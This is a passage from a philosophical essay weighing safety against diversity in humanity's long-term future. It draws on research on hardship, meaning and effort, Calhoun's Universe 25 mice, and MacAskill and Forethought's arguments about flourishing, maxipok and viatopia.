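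If Inglehart is right, perceived danger matters as well as actual danger. He thinks support for authoritarian movements has grown in rich countries because inequality makes people feel insecure despite plentiful resources. People in a very safe society could also feel threatened, especially if their safety depended on everyone wearing a camera and on constant warnings about hidden enemies. They might then demand conformity from one another, even if the police needed only to stop people from building weapons.

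## What research shows about hardship and meaning

Critics of safety often predict that people in a safe society would become weak or see no point in their lives, even if the society kept all its variety. Psychologists have tested parts of this prediction, but their results are easy to misread because "struggle" can mean hardship, effort or danger. Hardship is something bad that happens to a person, such as losing a job or a child. Effort is hard work, which people often choose. Danger is a chance of serious harm, whether or not the harm ever comes. Practising the violin for hours a day takes great effort but involves little hardship or danger. A family that lives below a weak dam may be in danger for years without noticing.

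### Two to four misfortunes

The best-known evidence that some hardship helps people comes from Seery, Holman and Silver's *Whatever Does Not Kill Us* (2010). The researchers asked 2,398 adults, who closely matched the American population, whether they had ever experienced any of 37 kinds of bad event, such as an assault, a flood or the death of a parent. They then tracked the participants' distress, life satisfaction, everyday functioning and symptoms of post-traumatic stress over the next two years.

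On average, people who had been through more bad events did worse on all four measures. But people with a few bad events did better than people with none or many, and those with two to four tended to do best. Bad events during the study also affected people with a few earlier misfortunes less than they affected the others. These patterns remained when the researchers allowed for age, income, education and health.

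| Bad events in life so far | People | Average age | Diagnosed with depression or anxiety | Emotional stability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 194 | 44 | 9% | 4.7 |
| 1 | 94 | 41 | 9% | 4.6 |
| 2 to 4 | 459 | 45 | 9% | 5.0 |
| 5 or more | 1,651 | 52 | 18% | 4.9 |

More than two-thirds of the sample had been through at least five bad events. So even if hardship caused these differences, most Americans would have been better off with less of it, and only about one in eight had too little.

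The study can't show that hardship was the cause, as Seery and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison also depends heavily on the 194 people who reported no bad events. Few people reach age 44 without a death or serious illness in the family, so some may have forgotten events or hurried through the list. They were less conscientious on average than people with two to four events, which fits that possibility. The results hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for personality, though they measured it with only ten questions.

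Later research supports the harm of hardship more firmly than its benefit. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger* (2018) describes laboratory tests in which people with moderate past adversity found icy water less painful and had a calmer physical response to a stressful test. In *Steeling or Sensitizing?* (2021), earlier misfortunes reduced the effect of later ones on older adults, but the later ones still made them more depressed, and the curve that Seery and colleagues had found didn't appear. *The accumulation of adverse life events across the life course* (2026) links more bad events to more symptoms of depression, less satisfaction and a lower quality of life.

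If a little hardship mainly protects people against later hardship, it is worth much less in a safe world. Seery and colleagues suggest that it may also make everyday annoyances easier to bear, which would still be useful there. They explain both benefits with the psychologist Richard Dienstbier's theory that stress toughens people if it is limited and they have time to recover, much as exercise makes them fit. On that theory, the stress need not come from misfortune. In one study Seery and colleagues cite, young adults who had held stressful jobs as teenagers coped better with stress at work than those who hadn't.

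### Growth that people remember

Many survivors believe that suffering improved them. Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann (2018), in *Does Growth Require Suffering?*, cite a review in which between 58% and 83% of participants reported growth after a trauma. To report growth accurately, a person has to remember what she was like before, compare that with what she is like now, and judge how much of the difference the event caused. *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth* (2019) adds that people usually think they are improving anyway, so they can easily credit the trauma for it.

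*Does Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth Reflect Genuine Positive Change?* (Frazier, Tennen and colleagues, 2009) avoided this problem by measuring people before the hardship occurred. The researchers surveyed 1,528 students at four American universities, and 1,281 of them again eight weeks later. In between, 122 of the students went through something that caused them considerable or extreme distress, most often the sudden death of a loved one or a threat to a loved one's life. The researchers asked these students how much they had grown and compared their answers with the changes in their scores between the two surveys.

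An abridged version in the Canadian Psychological Association's *Trauma Section Newsletter* gives the correlations. Even when the two surveys used nearly the same questions, the correlation between reported growth and measured change was only 0.22, so one accounted for about 5% of the variation in the other. Reported growth had no clear relationship with changes in gratitude, life satisfaction, overall relationships or the sense that life has meaning. Students who reported more growth had become more distressed on average, while those whose relationships or sense of meaning had measurably improved had become less distressed. Reporting growth may therefore be partly a way of coping with trauma.

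Eight weeks is a short time for growth, and 85% of these students were women. Reports may become more accurate over longer periods. In 2012, Stephen Joseph and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between reported and measured change in a community sample followed for six months. Frazier and colleagues also warn against concluding that nobody improves after a trauma, because a few of their students did, though the trauma may not have been the reason.

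Mangelsdorf and colleagues combined 122 studies that measured people repeatedly, with 98,436 participants in all. After major events, people tended to gain self-esteem, better relationships and a greater sense of mastery, but not a greater sense of meaning. The gains followed good events, such as the birth of a child, as well as bad ones, and there was no general evidence that bad events had the stronger effect. Most of the studies with a comparison group found no significant difference between people who had experienced the event and people who hadn't, so many of the gains might have come with time alone.

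These findings are a problem for Hick's claim that people need hardship to develop good characters. The studies measure wellbeing more than virtue, but evidence that hardship improves character is also limited. *Character Growth Following Collective Life Events* (2021) quotes a review that found little evidence of positive personality change after adversity.

### Purpose in poor countries

People in poor countries report a greater sense of meaning than people in rich ones, which is surprising if hardship doesn't reliably give individuals that sense. *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (Oishi and Diener, 2014) used surveys of about 140,000 people in 132 countries. Life satisfaction was much higher in rich countries, but people in poor countries were more likely to say yes when asked, "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?" (as worded in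 Today).

People in poor countries are more religious, which partly explains why more of them feel that their lives have meaning. Religion could produce such a gap by itself, even if poverty had no effect on anyone's sense of meaning. Suppose that in every country, 95% of religious people and 70% of everyone else feel that their lives have meaning. In a poor country where 90% of people are religious, about 93% of the population will feel this way, compared with about 78% in a rich country where 30% are religious. In the real data, religion explained only part of the gap, though it still mattered after Oishi and Diener controlled for education, birth rates and individualism. PBS also mentions strong family ties.

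Hardship might still add to people's sense of meaning indirectly, if it makes them religious. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* reports an explanation on which the main function of religion is to help people cope with misery. A country that became comfortable would then become less religious and, as a result, lose some of its sense of meaning. This may be true, but comparing countries at a single point in time can't establish it. Countries also differ in many ways besides hardship, and people may understand the question differently in different languages.

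We can't use national averages to draw conclusions about individuals either. Countries where more people feel that their lives have meaning tend to have lower average satisfaction (a correlation of −0.33), although individuals who feel this way are usually more satisfied than those who don't. Catapano, Quoidbach and colleagues (2022) argue in *Financial Resources, Meaning and Happiness* that people with little money rely more on a sense of meaning to be happy because they can't buy other pleasures. Meaning would then be more important to their happiness, but they wouldn't necessarily have more of it.

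In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries and also found a weaker sense of meaning in countries with higher income per head. They stress that this doesn't show economic growth reduces meaning, and their sample includes no low-income countries. Their questions about childhood are more useful here because they separate kinds of hardship. Adults who remembered their families struggling for money reported somewhat more meaning in the United States and Argentina, but those who remembered abuse or feeling like an outsider reported less in nearly every country.

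Adults who had been abused as children were more likely to volunteer, give to charity and help strangers, but less likely to say that they showed love and care for other people. The idea that hardship simply improves or damages character can't explain both results. The participants were recalling their childhoods, so their present feelings may have affected what they remembered.

### Why people run for charity

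People generally look for the easiest way to reach a goal, yet they often value something more because they worked for it. Psychologists call this the effort paradox. *The effort hypothesis at the heart of the virtuous circle* (2025) argues for one explanation, that people weigh effort against its benefits and avoid it only when it doesn't seem worthwhile. But the result can't be the only benefit they care about, because working for it seems to affect how much they value it.

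*Searching for meaning is associated with costly prosociality* describes experiments by Christopher Olivola and Eldar Shafir in which people offered more money to a charity, and found its event more meaningful, if they had to run several miles instead of attending a picnic. *The Martyrdom Effect* mentions a similar finding that people like a group more after a severe initiation. According to *Against frictionless AI* (2026), extra effort can make even a pointless task feel more purposeful, and students who have to struggle with material understand and remember it better than those given ready-made answers.

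People can also learn to like effort. *The pleasure of effort* (2025) reviews experiments in which researchers used heart measurements to gauge how hard participants were trying on memory tasks, then rewarded them for their effort regardless of their scores. Participants were later more willing to choose effortful tasks, even without an immediate reward. Parents in a safe world could presumably teach children to enjoy hard work similarly, by praising them for persisting.

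*Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* (2026) found that people valued a reward more after working for it when it was for themselves, but not when it was for someone else. The charity runners seem to be a counterexample, perhaps because they had a cause in mind, while the people in the laboratory were earning money for strangers. The researchers suggest testing whether people would respond differently if the money went to a friend.

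Most of these experiments involve small tasks, so we can't infer from them what a lifetime of easy living would do. Still, they fit the importance that James and Bradford gave to effort. They are also encouraging for anyone who hopes to fill a safe world with designed challenges, because the effort mattered without anyone having to be poor, ill or in danger.

### Soldiers and mice

Researchers have much less evidence about danger, because it is hard to separate from the harm it leads to. Studies of soldiers come closest to separating the two. Seery and colleagues cite one in which American veterans who had been on the edge of combat in Vietnam improved psychologically during their service, compared with both those who had fought directly and those who had seen no combat. Moderate danger may be good for people, or these soldiers may have benefited from the comradeship and sense of purpose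 of serving near the front without experiencing the worst of its horrors.

People who think safety itself ruins a society often cite an experiment on mice. In 1968, the American researcher John B. Calhoun put four pairs of mice into a pen called Universe 25. He explains in *Death Squared* (1973) that he wanted to remove the usual causes of death. The mice had no predators or epidemics, the temperature stayed comfortable, and they had food for 9,500 and nest boxes for 3,840. The pen was about 2.6 metres square, and its walls were too high for them to climb out.

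At first the mouse population doubled every 55 days. After it reached 620, growth slowed sharply. Older males already held every territory, and the young males couldn't leave. Many gathered near the centre of the floor, where they mostly sat still and sometimes savaged one another. Mothers wounded or abandoned their young. Many of the mice that grew up in these conditions never learned to court or mate. Calhoun called the males among them the "beautiful ones" because they only ate, drank, slept and groomed themselves, and had no scars. The population peaked at 2,200 on day 560, and no mouse born after day 600 survived. In June 1972, only 122 mice were left, all too old to breed.

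Calhoun thought the same thing could happen to humans, and the history magazine Distillations notes that people still use Universe 25 as a gloomy metaphor for society. But the mice were crowded as well as safe, and Cabinet (2011) points out that space was the one thing in short supply. At the population's peak, each mouse had less floor space than the area of a credit card, though it could also use the walls and nest boxes. Calhoun says young mice in the wild move away if they find no place in a group, but his walls prevented this.

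John Calhoun's mouse experiment could not show whether safety caused the colony's collapse, because he had no equally safe pen that mice could leave and no equally crowded pen with predators. His mice also came from an inbred laboratory strain, so they were almost identical genetically, and a more varied population might have coped differently.

Crowding may still have been to blame, despite two facts that seem to count against it. A fifth of the nest boxes were usually empty, even at the peak, but a mouse still had to push through a crowd whenever it wanted to eat. And when Calhoun's colleague Halsey Marsden moved small groups of mice to roomy new pens, they still hardly bred, but they had already grown up in the crowd, often without proper care from their mothers. Calhoun himself blamed a shortage of social roles, which arose because too many young mice survived and none could leave. People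 in safe countries have avoided such a surplus of young by having fewer children, and they can invent new roles in a way that mice can't.

### The people who can't answer

Survivor bias is the error of judging a danger or hardship only by the people who came through it. Imagine that a famine strikes 1,000 people whose toughness is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and kills the 300 least tough. The group's average toughness is 50 before the famine, and the survivors' average is 65. A researcher who meets only the survivors might conclude that famine makes people tougher, even though nobody became tougher.

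Every human study of hardship described above has some of this bias. Seery and colleagues recruited people by telephoning homes, so they missed anyone whom misfortune had killed or left without a home. This makes hardship look less harmful than it is, and could partly explain why a few bad events appear beneficial. The effect is probably modest, because bereavements made up about two-fifths of the events, and losing a parent rarely kills an adult. The bias matters more when we compare meaning in life between countries, because surveys of adults in poor countries leave out the children who died of malaria.

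Frazier and colleagues measured people beforehand, but that solves only part of the problem. About one student in six didn't take the second survey, and some may have missed it because something terrible had happened to them. Researchers would need to follow everyone who faced a hardship and include those who died or left the study in the results. Even then, they would have to decide how to weigh one person's death against another's gain in patience, which is a moral question.

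### Feeling that life has a point

Psychologists usually study whether people *feel* that their lives have meaning. Catapano and colleagues define meaning as the experience of one's life as having value, purpose and coherence, and they call it a subjective judgment. That judgment can be wrong. The Aum Shinrikyo attackers in Tokyo may have had an intense sense of purpose, but that didn't make what they did worthwhile. The judgment can also be too negative, as when a nurse who has saved hundreds of lives feels after a bad week that her own life is pointless.

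The same problem affects the research on effort. Someone who likes a group more after a painful initiation may have noticed something valuable about loyalty, or may be reluctant to admit that she suffered for nothing. Bradford could say that the effort was valuable in itself, and a sceptic could say that people make excuses for wasted effort, but both would expect the same answers on a questionnaire.

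Some philosophers think that only experiences matter, so a feeling of meaning is equally good whether it comes from a brain implant or from hardship. Those who think that meaning depends on what a person does can't treat a high survey score as proof that a life is going well.

Surveys can still test some of the critics' predictions. If people who grow up in safety usually felt that their lives were empty, that would be a serious harm even if they were mistaken, because the feeling is painful. But Oishi and Diener found more satisfaction in rich countries and a greater sense of meaning in poor ones, and we can't determine from their data how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

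## How much risk variety could justify

Surveys can't tell us how much danger a more valuable world would be worth, but a simple rule turns a judgment about value into a limit on risk. Suppose a uniform world is worth $v$ times as much as a varied one, and extinction is worth nothing. If $p_V$ and $p_U$ are the chances that the varied and the uniform world survive, the varied world is the better bet only when

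$$p_V > v\,p_U$$

The table assumes that the uniform world has a 99% chance of surviving.

| Value of the uniform world (varied world = 1) | Break-even chance of survival for the varied world | Extra risk that variety justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | None |
| 0.99 | 98% | About 1 percentage point |
| 0.95 | 94% | About 5 points |
| 0.18 | 18% | About 81 points |

These values of $v$ are only illustrations. The last comes from the toy version of the saturation view, where a hundred lives of one type were worth about 0.18 times as much as ten lives of each of ten types. Changing the arbitrary 10 in that formula would change the ratio. Forethought doesn't ask readers to accept the saturation view outright in its draft on the subject. Baum and Owe, who give diversity little weight, would put $v$ close to 1.

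$v$ can also be greater than 1. On the total view, if every life in the uniform world contains 100 units of welfare and the average life in the varied one contains 99, $v$ is about 1.01. Even a varied world that was certain to survive would then be no better than a uniform world with a 99% chance of surviving. How much risk variety could justify therefore depends mostly on the theory of value.

People can also use the rule in reverse. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define amounts of value by gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first and extinction is better than a guarantee of the second. On this definition, saying that $v$ is 0.18 means being willing to accept those terrible odds. Someone who finds the odds absurd has a reason to reject either the figure or the theory that produced it.

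### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the expected value of the long-run future as the product of two factors. Surviving is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is how good the future will be if we avoid one, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve.

He gives the example of Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%. Removing all the risk would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2%. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all the risk.

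The 72% covers every possible improvement, including better treatment of animals and wiser government. Variety may be a small part of it, so it doesn't follow that variety is worth 36 times as much as safety. Variety would justify a large risk if it raised Flourishing from 10% to 12.5%, which would make $v$ 0.8. If it raised Flourishing only to 10.1%, it would justify lowering the chance of survival from 80% to about 79.2%.

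The factor of 36 also depends heavily on the two guesses. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives a range from 1.9 (if Surviving is 65% and Flourishing is 50%) to 9,801 (if they are 99% and 1%).

Setting the value of extinction at zero is another simplification. Forethought thinks that if only humans died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation eventually. Suppose human extinction would on average leave a future half as good as the varied world. If $v$ is 0.95, the break-even chance of survival falls from 94% to 89%, so variety justifies about twice as much extra risk. This adjustment applies to a plague that infects only people, but not to a disaster that sterilises the planet.

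### A narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. They argue that such futures are a narrow target, which a rich, free and peaceful civilisation could easily miss. One reason they give is that the factors that make a future good may multiply rather than add. If a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its average value is about 0.03, even though each factor averages 0.5.

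Their examples of failure include a world of happy, free clones. Suppose a civilisation scores 0.9 on each of five things, including variety, and then its variety falls to 0.1.

| How the five scores combine | Value before | Value after | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Someone who multiplies would accept a chance of survival as low as 11% to keep the variety, while someone who averages would require at least about 81%, even though both agree about how much variety the world has lost. Multiplying is plausible for some combinations, since great happiness seems to be worth little to people who have no freedom. But anyone who multiplies also has to defend the less plausible judgment that identical happy lives would be worth almost nothing.

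The narrow target can also count against variety. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, there must be a single most efficient way to use them, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. A varied civilisation would then miss the target because it was varied. They list too much sameness among the ways to lose most of the future's value, but only if diversity matters morally. So the claim that great futures are rare makes it more important to find out whether variety is good, but doesn't settle the question.

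### Futures in the middle

Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of aiming only to avoid existential catastrophe, would be reasonable if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy. If it were true, a uniform future would be either almost as good as a varied one, so that variety justified hardly any risk, or so bad that it counted as an existential catastrophe itself. Maxipok is reasonable in both cases, but it goes wrong when $v$ is something like 0.95 or 0.6, because uniformity is then a serious loss without being a catastrophe.

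MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy. One is that any civilisation that is good enough will gradually reach the best possible state. They answer that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care about it, or might avoid arguments that could change his mind.

Another argument is that value has a fairly low upper limit, so most civilisations that survive will get close to it. In its favour, few people would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But even if value has such a limit, badness doesn't seem to, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Futures could then range from wonderful to far worse than extinction.

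The remaining argument is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than nearly all the others, so any future without it would be comparatively worthless. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but point out that different groups may divide up the resources. If 30% went to groups that put them to the best use, the future would have about 30% of the greatest possible value, which is neither of Dichotomy's two outcomes.

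I find that reply convincing against the strict version of Dichotomy, but it doesn't show that uniformity lies in the middle, which still depends on what variety is worth.

### Why survival might come first anyway

People who put survival first don't need Dichotomy to be strictly true. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects that maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it should be judged by how often it is good advice compared with other rules people might follow. He also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy plausible, in which most of the changes that could lock in and take us away from the best futures would leave us with less than a tenth of the value we could have had. Those changes would therefore count as existential catastrophes, and following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them.

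Survival also has practical advantages as a goal. Rival governments can much more easily agree not to kill everybody than agree on which cultures or institutions should last. Extinction is certainly permanent, whereas people have often been wrong about which political changes would last. Forethought itself says that if the case for working on Flourishing fails, it is probably because such work is hard to do successfully.

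These points can change the conclusion about the strong world government that would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% less valuable. The example assumes that the loss would last forever. If there is only a 10% chance of that, and people would otherwise restore nearly everything, the expected loss is about 0.5%, and the government is the better choice. The two options are equally good if the chance that the loss is permanent is 20%.

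MacAskill and Assadi reply that permanence may soon become much easier. Advanced AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, checking themselves against stored copies to make sure their goals hadn't changed. Once groups have settled different star systems, each might be able to defend its territory against much stronger attackers. Even a dictator who was secure for only ten years could use those years to gain another twenty, and by then might have the technology to stay in power forever.

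I think the defence of survival is still good for most decisions, because few laws or policies have a one in five chance of shaping the next million years. It is weakest for the most important choice here, whether to create a powerful institution meant to last forever.

### When we don't know what variety is worth

Few people are certain of any theory of value. It is natural to average over the theories, but the result depends on how we put them on a common scale. Suppose someone thinks $v$ is equally likely to be 1 or 0.18. If the varied world is worth 1 on both theories, the uniform world is worth 0.59 on average, and the break-even chance of survival is 58%. If the *uniform* world is instead worth 1 on both theories, the varied world is worth 1 on the first theory and 5.5 on the second, or 3.25 on average. The break-even chance then falls to 30%, although the person's beliefs haven't changed.

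Moorhouse and MacAskill find the same problem in a choice between two gambles. The cautious one has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They divide their confidence among three theories and try several ways of comparing the theories. One method strongly favours the cautious gamble, another slightly favours it, and a third strongly favours the ambitious one.

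Philosophers disagree about which method is right. A precise figure for acceptable risk therefore depends on at least two disputed choices, one about what variety is worth and one about how to weigh conflicting theories. Someone could reasonably refuse any large risk that looks good under only one method.

### Danger for volunteers and danger for everyone

The rule also treats people alive today as a tiny part of the future's value. With eight billion people alive, one extra percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million deaths on average. MacAskill accepts that we may have special obligations to people alive now, and that these generally favour survival. Forethought calculates, from what Americans will pay to reduce their own risk of death, that the United States should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country.

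We could add a separate term for these obligations. Suppose keeping today's people alive matters as much as the whole varied future, whichever world they live in. The condition becomes $p_V > p_U(v+1)/2$, which halves the extra risk that variety can justify. If $v$ is 0.95, the limit on extra risk is about 2.5 points instead of 5. Nobody knows the right weight, but any positive weight lowers the limit when $v$ is below 1.

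Consent is harder to put into a formula. A woman who climbs without a rope has chosen the danger, knows roughly how great it is and could have stayed at home. A society that accepts a higher risk of extinction for the sake of variety imposes that risk on everyone, including people who would happily live in a uniform world. A referendum wouldn't solve this, because people who voted against the risk would still face it, as would children too young to vote.

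Societies impose some risks on people without asking each of them. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but pedestrians also benefit from ambulances and deliveries. If variety is good in itself without being good *for* anyone, the people who bear the risk may get nothing in return. Imposing danger on them is therefore harder to justify by variety's intrinsic value than by benefits they share, such as the discovery of better ways to live.

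Uniformity can be imposed too. A government that closes the last school teaching in a minority language takes something from its speakers without their consent. So a planner has to justify both losses to the people who would suffer them. Death is usually harder to justify, but the objection doesn't show that safety should always come first.

People who value struggle can mostly avoid this problem, because they can choose dangerous activities such as mountain climbing without exposing others to threats such as plagues. The value of climbing is therefore no reason to accept a higher risk of human extinction. The conflict remains only where the freedom to live differently also gives people the means to destroy everyone.

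### Stopping on higher ground

Given so much uncertainty, MacAskill proposes postponing the choice. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he uses the word "viatopia" for an intermediate stage in which society doesn't yet know what the best future looks like but is well placed to reach something close to it. He compares humanity to travellers lost in the wilderness, who don't know where they should end up but can still climb to higher ground and look around. The "long reflection" is one version of the idea. In *Better Futures*, he suggests that a viatopia would have very low existential risk, room for many moral views, many possible futures still open, and careful ways of making major decisions.

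Even people who doubt the value of variety have a reason to keep it for now, because it is much easier to lose than to rebuild. Nobody can recreate an old language or tradition exactly. If people keep variety, they can still choose a uniform world should philosophers later prove it best, but once everyone has become alike, it may be too late to reverse the choice. This argument for postponing the choice works for any $v$, but it justifies only a modest extra risk of extinction, because extinction closes off even more options than uniformity does.

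The parts of viatopia are in tension because keeping risk low may require control, and whoever has that control could suppress other moral views. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill says that concentrating power to get through a dangerous period is "not an insane view". He rejects it partly because people who win total power tend to be ruthless, and partly because people reflect better when equals can challenge them. He would rather a coalition of democracies built superintelligent AI than one country alone. If each of five countries had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of all five doing so would be about one in 3,000. The risks wouldn't really be independent, since a single crisis could push all five towards authoritarianism, but a coalition would still be safer than one government.

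Openness and stability also conflict. Forethought wants a wide range of futures to stay possible, but also wants viatopia's institutions to be hard to overthrow. MacAskill compares the task to the American Constitutional Convention, where delegates fixed a process that left room for experiment. But the delegates also entrenched a wrong, by protecting the slave trade and barring any amendment that would let Congress end it before 1808. Americans eventually abolished slavery by amending the constitution, but only after a civil war.

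Keeping every large option open would mean forbidding some irreversible acts. A group that wanted to claim a thousand star systems would have to wait, even if settling them was central to its religion. MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there, and clauses that make major treaties expire unless governments renew them. Such clauses let people correct mistakes, but it would be dangerous for an arms-control treaty to lapse during a quarrel. It would be safer to require renewal for rules about how people live, and to make the few rules that prevent mass killing much harder to drop.

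How long we could justify waiting to choose a final form of society depends on the remaining risk. Suppose choosing one would end all danger, while waiting leaves a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per century. Waiting a thousand years would then reduce the future's expected value by about 1%, and ten thousand years would reduce it by about 10%. Better knowledge could easily make up for a 1% loss, but at a risk of 1% per century, even the thousand-year wait would reduce expected value by about 10%.

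AI could shorten the wait by working through arguments quickly. But Stefan Torges's essay *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought, November 2026) is subtitled "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming," and some evidence about how to live does seem to need time. A child in a new kind of community still takes about twenty years to grow up, and it may take several generations to find out whether the community can last.

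Variety might not survive without help while people debate whether it matters. If the world lost one language a month, its roughly 7,000 languages would disappear in less than six centuries. The rate would presumably fall once only widely spoken languages were left, but a society that simply waited could still make the choice by neglect. A viatopia would need to pay for schools, translation and new communities during the debate.

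It would also have to be safe before anyone could risk waiting. Until then, people may still face choices like the one about the world government, with less time to think and less agreement about the odds. They could prefer emergency measures that end automatically, but they would have to judge whether the people in charge would let those measures end.
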